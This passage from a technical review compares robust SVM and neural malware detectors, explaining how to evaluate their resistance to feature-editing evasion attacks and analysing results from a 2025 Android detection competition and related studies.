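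Distances in the two spaces can differ greatly. The squared distance between two transformed samples is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). For the common Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), an input shift of Euclidean length r therefore becomes a shift of

√(2 − 2e^(−γr²))

For yes-or-no features, r² is the number of edits. If γ is 0.01, one edit moves the transformed sample by 0.14, 25 edits move it by 0.67, and 100 edits move it by 1.12. No number of edits can move it further than √2, or about 1.41.

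Xu and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, robustness in the transformed space implies robustness on the inputs. The reverse need not hold. Most points near a transformed input φ(x) are not the transform of any input, so a detector trained against all of them also guards against attacks that nobody can carry out, which may lower its detection accuracy on unperturbed samples.

With the hinge loss and equal radii in the transformed space, the rescaling argument applies again, and the robust kernel SVM matches an ordinary kernel SVM with a smaller C. A region defined by actual edits to a sample is harder to handle. Globerson and Roweis left the kernel version of FDROP as an open problem because deleting a feature changes the kernel values.

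Russu and colleagues argue that robust-optimisation methods are hard to adopt because they are complex, scale poorly and make demanding theoretical assumptions. They keep the ordinary training method but change the kernel, its settings and the relative penalty for errors on the two classes, aiming for a boundary that encloses the legitimate data more tightly.

The Gaussian kernel shows why this can help. Far from all training samples, every similarity is close to zero, so the score is close to b. If b is positive, the detector flags files unlike its training data, and an attacker has to imitate benign files closely instead of just moving away from known malware. But the detector will also flag legitimate files unlike any in the training data. Russu and colleagues report better security on spam and PDF malware. *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (Russu, 2017) evaluates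 the PDF detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 1%, so a detector can't look robust just because it flags more files.

### A measured trade-off with squared loss

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, train kernel models against shifts of up to δ in the transformed space. They use squared loss instead of the hinge loss, so their method is a relative of the SVM. The worst shift raises the loss on one sample from (y − f(x))² to

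(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where ‖f‖ is the length of the weights in the transformed space. This formula is exact, while the worst shift of the inputs is generally hard to find for a nonlinear model.

The robustness comparison uses Abalone, a data set for predicting the age of shellfish from body measurements. Scores are R² values, where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse than that.

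| Training | No attack | Euclidean shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.1 in every feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (kernel ridge regression) | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| δ shrinking with sample size | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Euclidean shifts of the inputs | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

A radius of 0.01 barely lowered the score on clean data and considerably improved both scores under attack. Raising the radius to 0.1 lowered the clean score by a third and helped only against the stronger attack. Against the Euclidean attack, the larger radius did worse than the smaller one, just as too tight a cap did worse than a looser one in the 101-feature example.

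The values of δ are not comparable with the attack sizes in the table. With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, a δ of 0.1 covers input shifts of up to 0.07. (The conversion table in the paper has δ where the distance formula gives δ², which would make this 0.23.)

Training directly against shifts of the inputs barely improved on ordinary training, even though the attacks changed the inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that their own formulation is easier to optimise. The input-trained models relied on an approximate search for the worst shift and ran for a fixed 300 passes through the data, so the weak results may reflect incomplete training more than a flaw in bounding shifts of the inputs.

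## Measuring and reporting clean and attacked performance

How a researcher tests a hardened SVM can change the result as much as the defence does. A fair comparison with an ordinary SVM uses the same data and false positive rate for both, and a separate attack on each.

1. Sort the apps by date, train on the earlier ones and test on the later ones.
2. Train the ordinary and the hardened detector on the same apps and features.
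3. Set each detector's threshold so that both flag the same share of unaltered benign apps, such as 1%.
4. Measure the detection rate on unaltered malicious test apps.
5. Alter only the malicious test apps, choosing the changes separately for each detector, and leave the thresholds alone.
6. Repeat step 5 with larger attack budgets, and plot the detection rate against the budget.
7. Repeat the whole test on other periods or training samples to see how much the results vary.

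The benign apps and the threshold are the same in steps 5 and 6, so the false positive rate does not change and the plot shows only lost detections.

Before step 5, the researcher has to define the attacker. In their 2014 chapter on SVM security, Biggio and colleagues require the researcher to state the attacker's goal, how much the attacker knows and which features the attacker can change. They advise against assuming much less than full knowledge, because a detector that is safe only while its features or training method stay secret may fail without warning.

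### Splitting the data by time

A random split often puts apps from the same month and the same malware family in both the training and test sets. The detector then learns from malware that did not exist when some of the test apps appeared. The 2017 Sec-SVM experiment used random splits, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems* (Jafari and Shameli-Sendi, 2025) did the same with apps from 2011 to 2018. Such results can still indicate which detector is harder to evade, but the clean detection rates are probably too high.

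Splitting by date is not enough to make results comparable. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) examined two Android data sets that both covered 2014 to 2018 and followed earlier guidelines for time-ordered testing. Five detectors, including Drebin, consistently scored higher on one than on the other.

Part of the problem is deciding which date to use for an app. The date stored in its compiled code is easy to forge, and Android's development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date an app store published the app.

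The choice of app store matters even more. Drebin's F1 score was 0.78 when all the apps came from Google Play, and 0.90 when the benign apps came from Google Play and the malware came from other stores. When the researchers then swapped the stores in the test set, the score fell to 0.08. The detector had largely learned to tell the stores apart, so testing it against an attack might show little more than how easily an attacker can make malware resemble a Google Play app.

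Labeling also filters the data, because researchers often count an app as malicious only if several antivirus scanners flag it, and leave out apps flagged by fewer. In AndroZoo, a large public collection of apps, requiring at least four flags excludes over 56% of the apps with at least one. On one of the two data sets, lowering the minimum from 15 flags to two reduced the best detector's average F1 score over time from 0.84 to 0.77. On the other, changing the minimum made no clear difference. Chow and colleagues recommend a minimum of two.

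### Thresholds and the cost of false alarms

In most published comparisons, researchers read each detector's detection rate off its ROC curve at a chosen false positive rate, which sets the threshold using the benign test apps. A developer deploying a detector must set the threshold using earlier benign apps, and the false positive rate can change as new apps appear. A report should therefore give both the target false positive rate and the rate measured on the test set.

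Measuring a low false positive rate also takes many benign samples. In their 2013 tests on PDF malware, Biggio and colleagues fixed the rate at 0.5%, with 500 files in each test set. About half were benign, so the threshold depended on one or two files. A detector with a true rate of 1% can easily flag anywhere from none to six of 250 benign files, giving a measured rate of 0% to 2.4%. With 10,000 benign files, the measured rate would usually fall between 0.8% and 1.2%.

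Small differences in the false positive rate matter because most files are benign. Suppose lowering the threshold raises the detection rate from 90% to 92% and the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1%. The effect on 10,000 apps depends on how many are malicious.

| Share of malware | Additional malware caught | Additional false alarms | Correct alarms before | Correct alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
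| 50% | 100 | 25 | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 20 | 45 | 95.2% | 91.1% |
| 1% | 2 | about 50 | 64.5% | 48.2% |

If 1% of apps are malicious, the lower threshold adds about 25 false alarms for each additional detection, and more than half of all alarms are false. On a test set that is half malware, the same change looks like a clear gain. At the 1% rate, it is worthwhile only if missing a malicious app does at least 25 times as much harm as a false alarm. For the same reason, a hardened detector whose detection rate falls by two percentage points at an unchanged false positive rate may be a better choice than one that maintains its detection rate by doubling its false alarms.

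### The security evaluation curve

The plot from step 6 is the security evaluation curve. Its height measures clean detection at a budget of zero and robustness against k changes at a budget of k.

For a linear SVM with binary features, a researcher can compute the curve exactly, because the worst possible attack changes the features with the largest exploitable weights. Demontis and colleagues sort the features by absolute weight and work down the list, skipping any that the attacker cannot change or whose change would raise the score.

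The same list gives the smallest number of edits that evades the detector. Suppose an app scores 3 above the threshold, and the largest weights the attacker can exploit are 1.5, 1, 0.4 and 0.4. After three edits the app is still 0.1 above the threshold, and the fourth brings its score below it. The detection rate at budget k is the share of malicious apps that need more than k edits, so one pass down the list for each app gives the whole curve.

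This is exact only if the attacker can change each feature independently. If one change to a file switches several features at once, picking the largest weights may no longer be the best attack. The method also needs a small adjustment for features that are counts. In the PDF tests, the attacker kept adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the upper limit, then moved on to the next. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade the linear SVM.

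Two detectors' curves can cross, so which one is more robust may depend on the attack budget. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested neural networks that use Drebin's features. AT-MaxMA trains on a mixture of attacks, while PAD-SMA combines training on attacks with a second detector for signs of tampering.

| | AT-MaxMA | PAD-SMA |
|---|---|---|
| Detection after up to 10 changes | 76.7% | 63.7% |
| Detection after up to 50 changes | 34.8% | 10.2% |
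| Detection with no limit on changes | 3.4% | 5.4% |
| Median changes in successful attacks | 30 | 13 |

AT-MaxMA is clearly better than PAD-SMA when the attacker's changes are limited enough for either detector to be of much use. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi call PAD-SMA the strongest defence, but this is true only when the attacker can make unlimited changes, and both detectors then miss nearly all the malware.

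### What each summary keeps and hides

| Summary | What it keeps | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection at a fixed false positive rate | Performance at a threshold a developer might use | Performance at other thresholds |
| Partial AUC | Average detection over a range of low false positive rates | Where in the range a detector gains or loses |
| F1 | Missed malware and false alarms at one threshold | The effect of the malware share in the test set |
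| Accuracy | The share of all decisions that are correct | Errors on the smaller class |
| Average detection over budgets | The overall height of the security evaluation curve | Its shape, and any crossing |
| Median number of changes | The effort a typical evasion takes | Samples that are much easier to evade with |
| Area under time | Average performance over the test period | The trend, and a lucky choice of years |

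The spam and PDF comparison of five penalties used a partial AUC covering false positive rates up to 10%. Nine-tenths of that range lies above 1%, so if hardening lowered detection by 20 percentage points at every false positive rate below 1% and did not change it at higher rates, the average detection rate over the range would fall by only two points.

A detector that labels every app in the original Drebin data benign is useless but has high accuracy. F1 avoids this problem, but it depends on the share of malware. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's test, where about half the apps were malicious, an undefended neural network had an F1 score of 97.4% and AT-MaxMA had 95.1%. If 10% of the apps were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, the scores would be 86.6% and 69.5%. The gap would widen because AT-MaxMA raises three times as many false alarms.

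Demontis and colleagues average the detection rate over all attack budgets from 1 to a maximum of M changes. A detector that catches 90% of attacks for the first ten budgets and 10% for the next ten has the same average as one that stays at 50% throughout, although the first is much better against an attacker who can make only a few changes. The choice of M also affects the ranking, since a large M gives most of the weight to budgets that few attackers could use while keeping the file working.

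The median number of changes is misleading when it covers only successful attacks. Against PAD-SMA, an attack that ignored the second detector succeeded on 3.3% of the malware, with a median of two changes. A stronger attack succeeded on 94.6%, with a median of 13. The detector would seem more robust against the stronger attack if judged by the median alone. A median over all malicious samples avoids this problem if failed attacks are counted as needing more changes than the largest budget.

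Area under time (AUT) averages a score such as F1 over successive test periods, usually months. A detector whose score falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 has the same AUT as one that stays at 0.7. AUT also depends on the year of training, an effect that Chow and colleagues call temporal luck. On one data set, Drebin had an AUT of 0.63 when trained on 2016 and tested on 2017, but 0.80 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018.

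Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation of the AUT over several such splits. On that data set, Drebin had a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06, while DeepDrebin, a neural network with the same features, had a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. These ranges overlap heavily, but most of the variation comes from the years and affects both detectors, so comparing the detectors year by year is more informative. Drebin was ahead by 0.01 to 0.08 in three of the four splits and behind by 0.02 in the fourth.

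### Searched and verified worst cases for kernel SVMs

With a nonlinear kernel, the effect of one edit depends on the others, so ranking the features does not give the worst case. Researchers usually search for it by following the gradient of the score, but the search can stop too early. In the 2013 PDF tests, Biggio and colleagues first moved each malicious file in the direction that lowered its score fastest. Some files reached points where no small step lowered the score further, but the detector still flagged them.

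The researchers then added a term that drew the search toward known benign files. This made one SVM with a Gaussian kernel much easier to evade, although the detector was the same. The effect was larger for neural networks, which had seemed much more robust than the SVMs because the networks' scores were nearly flat far from the boundary. But the term made attacks on the linear SVM less effective, since the direct route was already the best one.

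A researcher can look for signs of a failed search in the curve itself. Detection should never rise with the budget, because an attacker with more changes available can always leave some unused. If the attacker can change every feature without limit, detection should fall to zero, since the attacker can copy a benign app that the detector passes. A curve that levels off above zero in that case shows a weak search. (If the attacker can only add features, detection may level off for a good reason.)

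Even a thorough search can fail to find an attack that exists. Verification instead computes a lower bound on the score a malicious sample can receive after any allowed change. If that bound is at or above the detection threshold, no allowed change evades the detector. The true robustness therefore lies between the share of malicious samples that verification proves safe and the share for which the search finds no attack.

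Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, start from interval arithmetic. Their program, SAVer, replaces each feature value with the range the attacker can reach and computes the resulting range of scores. This range is exact for a linear SVM with two classes, because each feature enters the score once. In a kernel SVM, each feature enters once for every training sample the detector uses, and interval arithmetic treats these occurrences as unrelated, so the computed range can be too wide. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic gives x − x a range of −2 to 2, although x − x is always 0.

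SAVer therefore adds a second calculation that tracks which feature each uncertainty comes from. Ranzato and Zanella illustrate this with a small SVM with two features and a polynomial kernel. Plain intervals put the score of an altered sample between −9.2 and 12.7, so its class could be either negative or positive. The second calculation narrows the range to between 0.2 and 3.1, which proves that the sample is still classified as positive. For other samples, the range still includes zero, so the result remains undecided.

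In *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, Liu, Gu and Qin (2023) obtain a tighter bound. They replace the equations that define the kernel score with penalties for breaking them, then adjust the penalties to raise the bound as far as possible. The method proved as many samples robust as SAVer did for linear SVMs, and more for nonlinear ones.

Both papers used images of digits and clothing, and an attacker who could shift every pixel slightly. That does not match an attacker who edits a few yes-or-no features. For a Gaussian kernel, though, a simple bound covers this case. Changing k features alters the squared distance to any training sample by at most k, so each similarity grows or shrinks by at most a factor of e^(γk). Suppose γ is 0.01, the bias is zero, and the malicious training samples add 5 to an app's score while the benign ones subtract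 3. After k edits the score is at least

5e^(−0.01k) − 3e^(0.01k)

The bound is positive up to k = 25, so with a threshold of zero, no set of 25 or fewer edits can evade the detector. At 26 edits the bound turns negative and no longer shows whether the app can evade detection. The true limit is probably higher, because the same edits can rarely move an app away from every malicious sample and toward every benign one.

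A proof of robustness covers only attacks within its stated budget. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier defence for detectors that read a file's raw bytes. That defence had a certified accuracy of 91% for edits of up to 128 bytes, but strong attacks insert thousands. The paper's own detector splits a file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes a majority vote. If an attack that overwrites part of the file can affect three chunks and malicious votes lead by six, the attack cannot change the verdict.

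### Weak attacks on malware defences

Results for PAD-SMA show how much a weak attack can overstate a defence's robustness. In an earlier evaluation, its accuracy stayed above 83% under 15 attacks with no limit on changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi built an attack for binary features and evaded PAD-SMA with 94.6% of the malware.

Many older attacks adjust features as if they could take any value between 0 and 1, then round the result at the end, which can undo the attack. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi instead switch the most strongly altered features one at a time until the app evades detection. With this change alone, a well-known attack evaded an undefended neural network every time, compared with 49% of the time with the next-best rounding method. Against PAD-SMA, its success rate rose from 8% to 37%.

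It matters even more whether the attack targets the whole defence. When the new attack ignored PAD-SMA's second detector, it got only 3.3% of the malware through. When the researchers excluded every app that the second detector flagged as suspicious, the attack's success rate was 100%, but this covered only 3.3% of the malware.

These attacks show that the earlier figure was far from the worst case. However, they edited lists of features, so they do not show that 94.6% of real malware could evade PAD-SMA and still work. Weak searches also distort comparisons between types of detector. A linear SVM is tested against its exact worst case, whereas a neural network is tested only against the best attack the search finds, so the network can look more robust than it is.

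### Signs of a faulty evaluation

Readers can easily spot unequal thresholds when a paper lists false positive rates, but cannot check for them when it gives only accuracy or F1. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's clean results, the undefended network detected 97.9% of malware with a 3.1% false positive rate, while AT-MaxMA detected 99.2% with a 9.6% false positive rate. AT-MaxMA flags more malware and more benign samples, so its higher detection rate does not show that training against attacks improved clean detection. The extra flagging may also explain part of its robustness.

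A robustness score reported at only one attack budget, rather than as a curve across budgets, is a warning sign, especially if the choice of budget is unexplained. A curve that ends before the hardened detector starts to fail is also a warning sign.

If a paper tests all its detectors on one set of altered samples, the attack probably targeted the undefended model. In the 2017 Android experiment, the attack on the plain SVM had about a 90% probability of adding a call that reads the text of an SMS. The attack on Sec-SVM changed that feature less than 0.03% of the time. Many of the edits made to evade the plain SVM would therefore have had little effect on Sec-SVM, making it look safer than it was. A careful paper states which detector's weights or gradients the attacker used.

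A gap of only a point or two between detectors should be interpreted cautiously if it comes from a single run. If the first detector alone catches b apps and the second alone catches c, the gap is b − c and its standard error is roughly √(b + c). A gap of 24 apps, as between Drebin and Sec-SVM on clean malware in the 2025 competition, is convincing if the detectors disagree on 60 apps but not if they disagree on 200. This standard error accounts only for the choice of test apps, so repeated training is still necessary. Error bars also need a definition. Biggio and colleagues, for example, plotted half a standard deviation on each side, which makes the spread look half as wide as the more common full standard deviation.

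Missing dates, a random split, and a test collection that overlaps with the training data are signs of old or duplicated data. Malware authors often release many near-identical copies of an app. Copies that appear in both the training and test sets raise the measured clean detection rate, and copies within the test set make error bars too narrow because they are not independent evidence. Such problems are common. Chow and colleagues found that 95% of the Android data sets they surveyed broke at least three of their recommendations.

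### What a report should state

| Item | Details |
|---|---|
| Data | Sources, dates, labelling rule, share of malware, treatment of duplicates |
| Split | Training and test periods, number of repeats |
| Threshold | Target and measured false positive rates, number of benign samples |
| Clean performance | Detection rates of the ordinary and hardened detectors at the same false positive rate |
| Attacker | Knowledge, features that can be added or removed, feature-space or problem-space attack |
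| Attack method | Exact, searched or verified, and which detector it targeted |
| Robustness | The full curve, from zero changes until each detector fails |
| Uncertainty | Spread over repeats, number of samples on which the detectors disagree |

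## Secured and plain SVMs compared on newer apps

The apps in the 2017 test of Sec-SVM are now well over a decade old. A 2025 competition and a 2026 study of evasion have since compared Sec-SVM with Drebin on apps from 2014 to 2022. When both detectors could use the full set of features, Sec-SVM detected unaltered malware at a rate about two percentage points lower than Drebin's in each test. Sec-SVM was much harder to evade in the competition, but in the 2026 study an attacker with a large budget evaded both detectors about equally often.

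### The competition's data and rules

ELSA, an EU project on secure and safe AI, built the benchmark for the competition. The training set has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malicious. The test set has 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from January 2020 to June 2022. All the apps come from AndroZoo. An app's date is the day VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus scanners, first received it. ELSA labelled an app malicious if at least ten scanners flagged it and benign if none did, and left out the rest. This threshold for malware is stricter than the minimum of two flags that Chow and colleagues recommend, so the competition's malware is probably easier to detect than malware in general.

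Teams ran ELSA's evaluation code themselves and submitted the results, which the organisers could check by rerunning the models. A detector qualified for the two evasion tracks if it flagged at most 1% of the benign apps. False positive rates still differed within this limit, as Drebin flagged 0.36% and the winning system 0.98%. The teams also had the benign test apps, so they could have adjusted a threshold on the same apps used to measure their false positive rate.

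Demontis and Biggio, two of the organisers of the Robust Android Malware Detection Competition, helped to develop Sec-SVM. The organisers supplied both Drebin and Sec-SVM as baselines, so poor training is less likely to explain Sec-SVM's losses on clean data here than in tests where other researchers rebuilt it.

### Detection with and without feature changes

The competition's main evasion track simulated changes to Drebin's list of about 1.46 million features. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report the detection rates, which convert to these numbers of apps out of 1,250:

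| Features changed | Drebin | Sec-SVM | Sec-SVM's gain or loss | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 966 (77.28%) | 942 (75.36%) | −24 | 21 |
| Up to 25 | 6 (0.48%) | 187 (14.96%) | +181 | 13 |
| Up to 50 | 1 (0.08%) | 133 (10.64%) | +132 | 11 |
| Up to 100 | 0 (0%) | 68 (5.44%) | +68 | 8 |

The standard errors treat the results as unpaired, as if each detector had classified its own random sample of 1,250 malicious apps. On that basis, the gap of 24 apps without an attack is only slightly larger than one standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The gaps under attack are 8 to 14 times their standard errors.

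In fact both detectors classified the same apps, so their results are paired. The clean gap would exceed two standard errors if the detectors disagreed on fewer than 144 of the 1,250 apps, but the number of disagreements cannot be worked out from the published totals. With 25 changes, the detectors disagreed on at most 193 apps. The paired standard error is therefore at most 14, and the gain of 181 is clearly real on these test apps. These figures do not account for the variation that would come from retraining the detectors on other apps.

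Since Sec-SVM also flagged slightly more benign apps than Drebin (22 against 18), a stricter threshold cannot explain why it caught less malware.

Sec-SVM's advantage shrinks as the attacker's budget grows. Of the apps it originally detected, it still caught 20% after 25 changes but only 7% after 100. ELSA's rules describe an attacker who knows the model itself, but the attack in the evaluation code searched for changes using only the detector's scores. It may have missed some that would have worked, so even these figures may be too high.

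### Modified files and later malware

Another track tested the detectors on modified app files instead of edited feature lists. The attacker in this track did not know the model or its features and could alter at most 100 features. The last track measured drift, the gradual change in apps over time, on four test sets of 25,000 apps, a tenth of them malicious. It scored the detectors by the area under time (AUT) for F1.

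| Detector | Unaltered malware detected | Detected after file changes | Drift score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 77.3% | 3.8% | 0.793 |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 11.7% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB, limit of 0.2 | 75.4% | 4.9% | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 59.2% | 35.8% | 0.616 |
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 77.7% | 0.782 |

Sec-SVM caught 146 of the modified malicious apps, while Drebin caught 47. The gap is more than seven standard errors, so the weight caps also help against real files, at least when the attacker is poorly informed and has a moderate budget. But Sec-SVM still missed 88% of the malware.

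C-PCT is a neural network that learns from new apps in stages and tries to preserve its earlier correct decisions. It had the highest detection rate after file changes among the official entries in this track, which did not include DeepTrust. However, it caught about 200 fewer unaltered malicious apps than Sec-SVM. Its robustness also did not extend to the feature-space track, where it did worse than Sec-SVM and its detection rate after 100 changes was 0.24%.

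In the drift track, Sec-SVM scored 0.022 below Drebin. Most of this gap probably reflects Sec-SVM's lower clean performance rather than faster ageing. If a tenth of the apps are malicious, the detection and false positive rates from the feature-space track give F1 scores of 0.856 for Drebin and 0.841 for Sec-SVM, a gap of 0.016 before any drift. Spreading the weights more evenly didn't protect Sec-SVM against drift or harm it much.

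A version of Drebin with fewer features scored only 0.687. Removing features to save computation can lower the score much more than capping their weights does, depending on which features remain.

### Why SVM-CB's caps did little against evasion

SVM-CB caps only the weights that Angioni and colleagues blame for a detector's decline over time. An attacker looking for a strongly negative weight can ignore whether the feature is becoming more or less common. For example, a feature with a weight of −2 and a stable frequency is an excellent target, but SVM-CB would not cap its weight.

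The competition entries capped 100 weights out of about 1.46 million. After up to 25 feature changes, SVM-CB caught 4.2% of the malware, compared with 0.5% for Drebin and 15.0% for Sec-SVM. After 100 changes, SVM-CB caught 2.3%. It also flagged 41 benign apps, more than twice as many as Drebin, so part of its small gain over Drebin may come from flagging more apps overall. Sec-SVM caught the same number of unaltered malicious apps as SVM-CB, with about half the false alarms and better detection under attack.

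Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues list two versions of SVM-CB, with limits of 0.8 and 0.2, that have identical results in every column of the feature-space track. Either one row is a copy of the other or the size of the limit hardly mattered. The two versions scored 0.7594 and 0.7597 in the drift track, which suggests that they were almost the same detector.

The weights that Angioni and colleagues published show how this could happen. They list 20 unstable features, ten of which have negative weights in the plain SVM, ranging from −0.26 to −0.60. A limit of 0.8 changes none of these ten weights, so it does nothing to stop an attacker from adding those features. A limit of 0.2 shrinks all ten, but it doesn't restrict large negative weights on features outside the chosen hundred.

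SVM-CB also did worse than Drebin in the drift track, which is more surprising because its caps were meant to resist drift. In the earlier test, SVM-CB started behind the plain SVM and overtook it after about ten months. The competition's test period lasted 30 months, which should have been long enough for a slower decline to put SVM-CB ahead. But SVM-CB's extra false alarms lower its F1 score at every date. Calculated from the feature-space track's rates, its score would be 0.825, or 0.031 below Drebin's, which is almost exactly the gap in the drift track.

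The setting may also have suited the older data better. The competition's training apps span three years instead of one, and its data have three times as many features, but the entries still capped only 100 of them. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that they set the limits by trial and error and suggest choosing them automatically.

### DeepTrust and the false positive limit

DeepTrust, which won the feature-space track, combines two neural networks, SAdvNet and wAdvNet, that use Drebin's features. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues trained both on malware with simulated changes. SAdvNet had stronger training of this kind than wAdvNet, and it flags apps more readily and raises more false alarms.

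The system flags an app if SAdvNet gives it a score of at least 0.78 out of 1. Otherwise, it runs wAdvNet and flags the app if that score is at least 0.5. If the wAdvNet score is lower, an additional check, trained on benign apps, determines whether to accept the app as benign. If the check rejects that result, the system goes back to the SAdvNet score and flags the app if it is at least 0.5.

| Detector | False alarms out of 5,000 | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
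|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-SVM | 22 | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Ordinary neural network | 19 | 75.4% | 15.3% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| wAdvNet | 22 | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| SAdvNet | 85 | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |
| DeepTrust | 49 | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |

SAdvNet flagged 1.7% of the benign apps, which is too many to qualify and almost four times as many as Sec-SVM flagged. Lowering Sec-SVM's threshold until it matched SAdvNet's 85 false alarms would also increase its detection rates, both on clean malware and under attack. The table therefore does not show how much of SAdvNet's lead comes from its training and how much from its threshold.

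The comparison with wAdvNet is cleaner because wAdvNet and Sec-SVM raised the same number of false alarms. They detected almost the same amount of unaltered malware. Under attack, wAdvNet detected slightly more malware than Sec-SVM at 25 changes and slightly less at 50 and 100. At this false positive rate, a linear detector with capped weights did about as well as a neural network trained against simulated attacks.

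DeepTrust kept most of SAdvNet's detections while cutting false alarms from 85 to 49. With 50 or more changes, it caught more malware than SAdvNet. An attacker generally has to get an app past both networks, which is harder than fooling either one. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that switching between networks also makes the scores unpredictable, so it is harder for an attacker to search for changes that work. This protection is weaker, because a better search might still find them.

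DeepTrust had higher detection rates than Drebin and Sec-SVM both with and without an attack. On unaltered malware, however, it detected 13 more apps than Drebin, a difference of less than one unpaired standard error, and it raised 31 more false alarms. The competition therefore does not establish that DeepTrust distinguishes malware from benign apps better than Drebin when there is no attack. After 25 changes, DeepTrust detected 541 malicious apps and Sec-SVM detected 187, a difference far too large to be due to chance. DeepTrust's measured false positive rate of 0.98% has a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so its rate on other benign apps could exceed 1%.

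Comparisons between neural and linear detectors call for caution because the ordinary neural network's results almost matched Sec-SVM's, even though it had no defence against evasion. On other data, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi improved the attack and then evaded an undefended neural network that used Drebin's features every time. The competition's search may therefore have been further from the worst case for neural networks than for linear detectors. If so, part of DeepTrust's lead over Sec-SVM is due to that difference in the search.

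DeepTrust's result on modified files raises the same doubt. It lost only 8 of its 979 detections in that track, but 438 when an attacker edited up to 25 features directly. The attack on files was evidently a poor match for DeepTrust, and the result is weak evidence that nobody could evade it with real apps. (The introduction to the paper puts its lead over C-PCT in this track at up to 217%. The correct figure is 117%, since DeepTrust caught 971 modified apps and C-PCT 448.)

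### Clean detection with all features and with 10,000

Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, compared Drebin and Sec-SVM on the competition's data and on another collection, which they call APG. APG has 89,335 training apps from 2014 to 2017 and 62,302 test apps from 2018. They trained each detector on APG twice, once with all features and once with only the top 10,000.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. Together with the detection rate, it determines how many false alarms a detector raises for each malicious app in the test set:

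false alarms per malicious app = detection rate × (1 − precision) / precision

| Detector and features | Detection rate | Precision | False alarms per 100 malicious apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, all | 84.86% | 72.50% | 32.2 |
| Sec-SVM, all | 82.66% | 72.03% | 32.1 |
| Drebin, 10,000 | 87.74% | 72.89% | 32.6 |
| Sec-SVM, 10,000 | 78.71% | 73.19% | 28.8 |

With all features, the two detectors raised almost the same number of false alarms, so the loss of 2.2 percentage points fairly measures the difference in clean detection. It is close to the competition's gap of 1.9 points. If about a tenth of the APG test apps are malicious, as is usual in such collections, the loss is also more than three standard errors. This makes the competition's small gap more credible than it would be alone.

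With 10,000 features, the gap between Drebin and Sec-SVM grew to 9.0 points, as Drebin gained 2.9 points and Sec-SVM lost 4.0. Sec-SVM raised 12% fewer false alarms than Drebin in this version, so comparing them at the same false-alarm rate would narrow the gap, though probably not by much.

A plausible reason is that caps reduce detection accuracy more when fewer features can take over the lost weight. In the 101-feature example, cutting the weak features from 100 to ten had the same effect. Yet Demontis and colleagues also used 10,000 features in 2017 and found only a slight loss, so the number of features cannot be the whole explanation. The choice of features, the tightness of the caps and the training program may also matter.

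The clean results on the competition's data need a correction. Scano and colleagues give detection rates of 77.28% for Drebin and 75.36% for Sec-SVM, the same as in the competition. They give precisions of 97.72% and 94%. But the competition's counts lead to other values:

Drebin: 966 / (966 + 18) = 98.17%

Sec-SVM: 942 / (942 + 22) = 97.72%

The precision printed for Drebin is exactly what Sec-SVM's should be. A precision of 94% would mean that Sec-SVM raised about 60 false alarms, or 1.2% of the benign apps, which would exceed the competition's limit. The F1 scores in the same table, 86.48% for Drebin and 85.09% for Sec-SVM, match the competition's counts but not the printed precisions. The error is almost certainly in the precision row, and Sec-SVM's false alarms on these data were about as rare as Drebin's.

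### Evasion with few changes and with many

Scano and colleagues attacked the 10,000-feature detectors with full knowledge of their weights, using 100 malicious apps that the detectors had caught. The attacker could change up to 50 features. Every attack on both detectors succeeded. Evading Drebin took an average of 1.0 feature changes, so nearly every app got past it after a single change. Evading Sec-SVM took an average of 6.2 changes.

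Sec-SVM thus forced the attacker to make about six times as many changes as the plain SVM did. The ratio was similar in the 2017 test, where the plain SVM took two changes to evade and Sec-SVM took fifteen. On the newer apps, however, evading either detector took far fewer changes. One reason may be the choice of the 10,000 features. The 2017 selection probably removed many rare features with accidentally large weights. Scano and colleagues followed the set-up of Pierazzi and colleagues, who instead selected features with a classifier, a method that can keep a rare feature if its weight is large.

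The attack modified real apps, but it needed no more feature changes than a simulated attack that edited the feature list directly. For these two linear detectors, the simulated worst case was therefore close to what an attacker can achieve with working apps. The modified apps were on average 0.17% larger than the originals. In a test of 50 modified apps, 46 still behaved as before, and Scano and colleagues attribute the four failures to the tools used to rebuild and monitor the apps.

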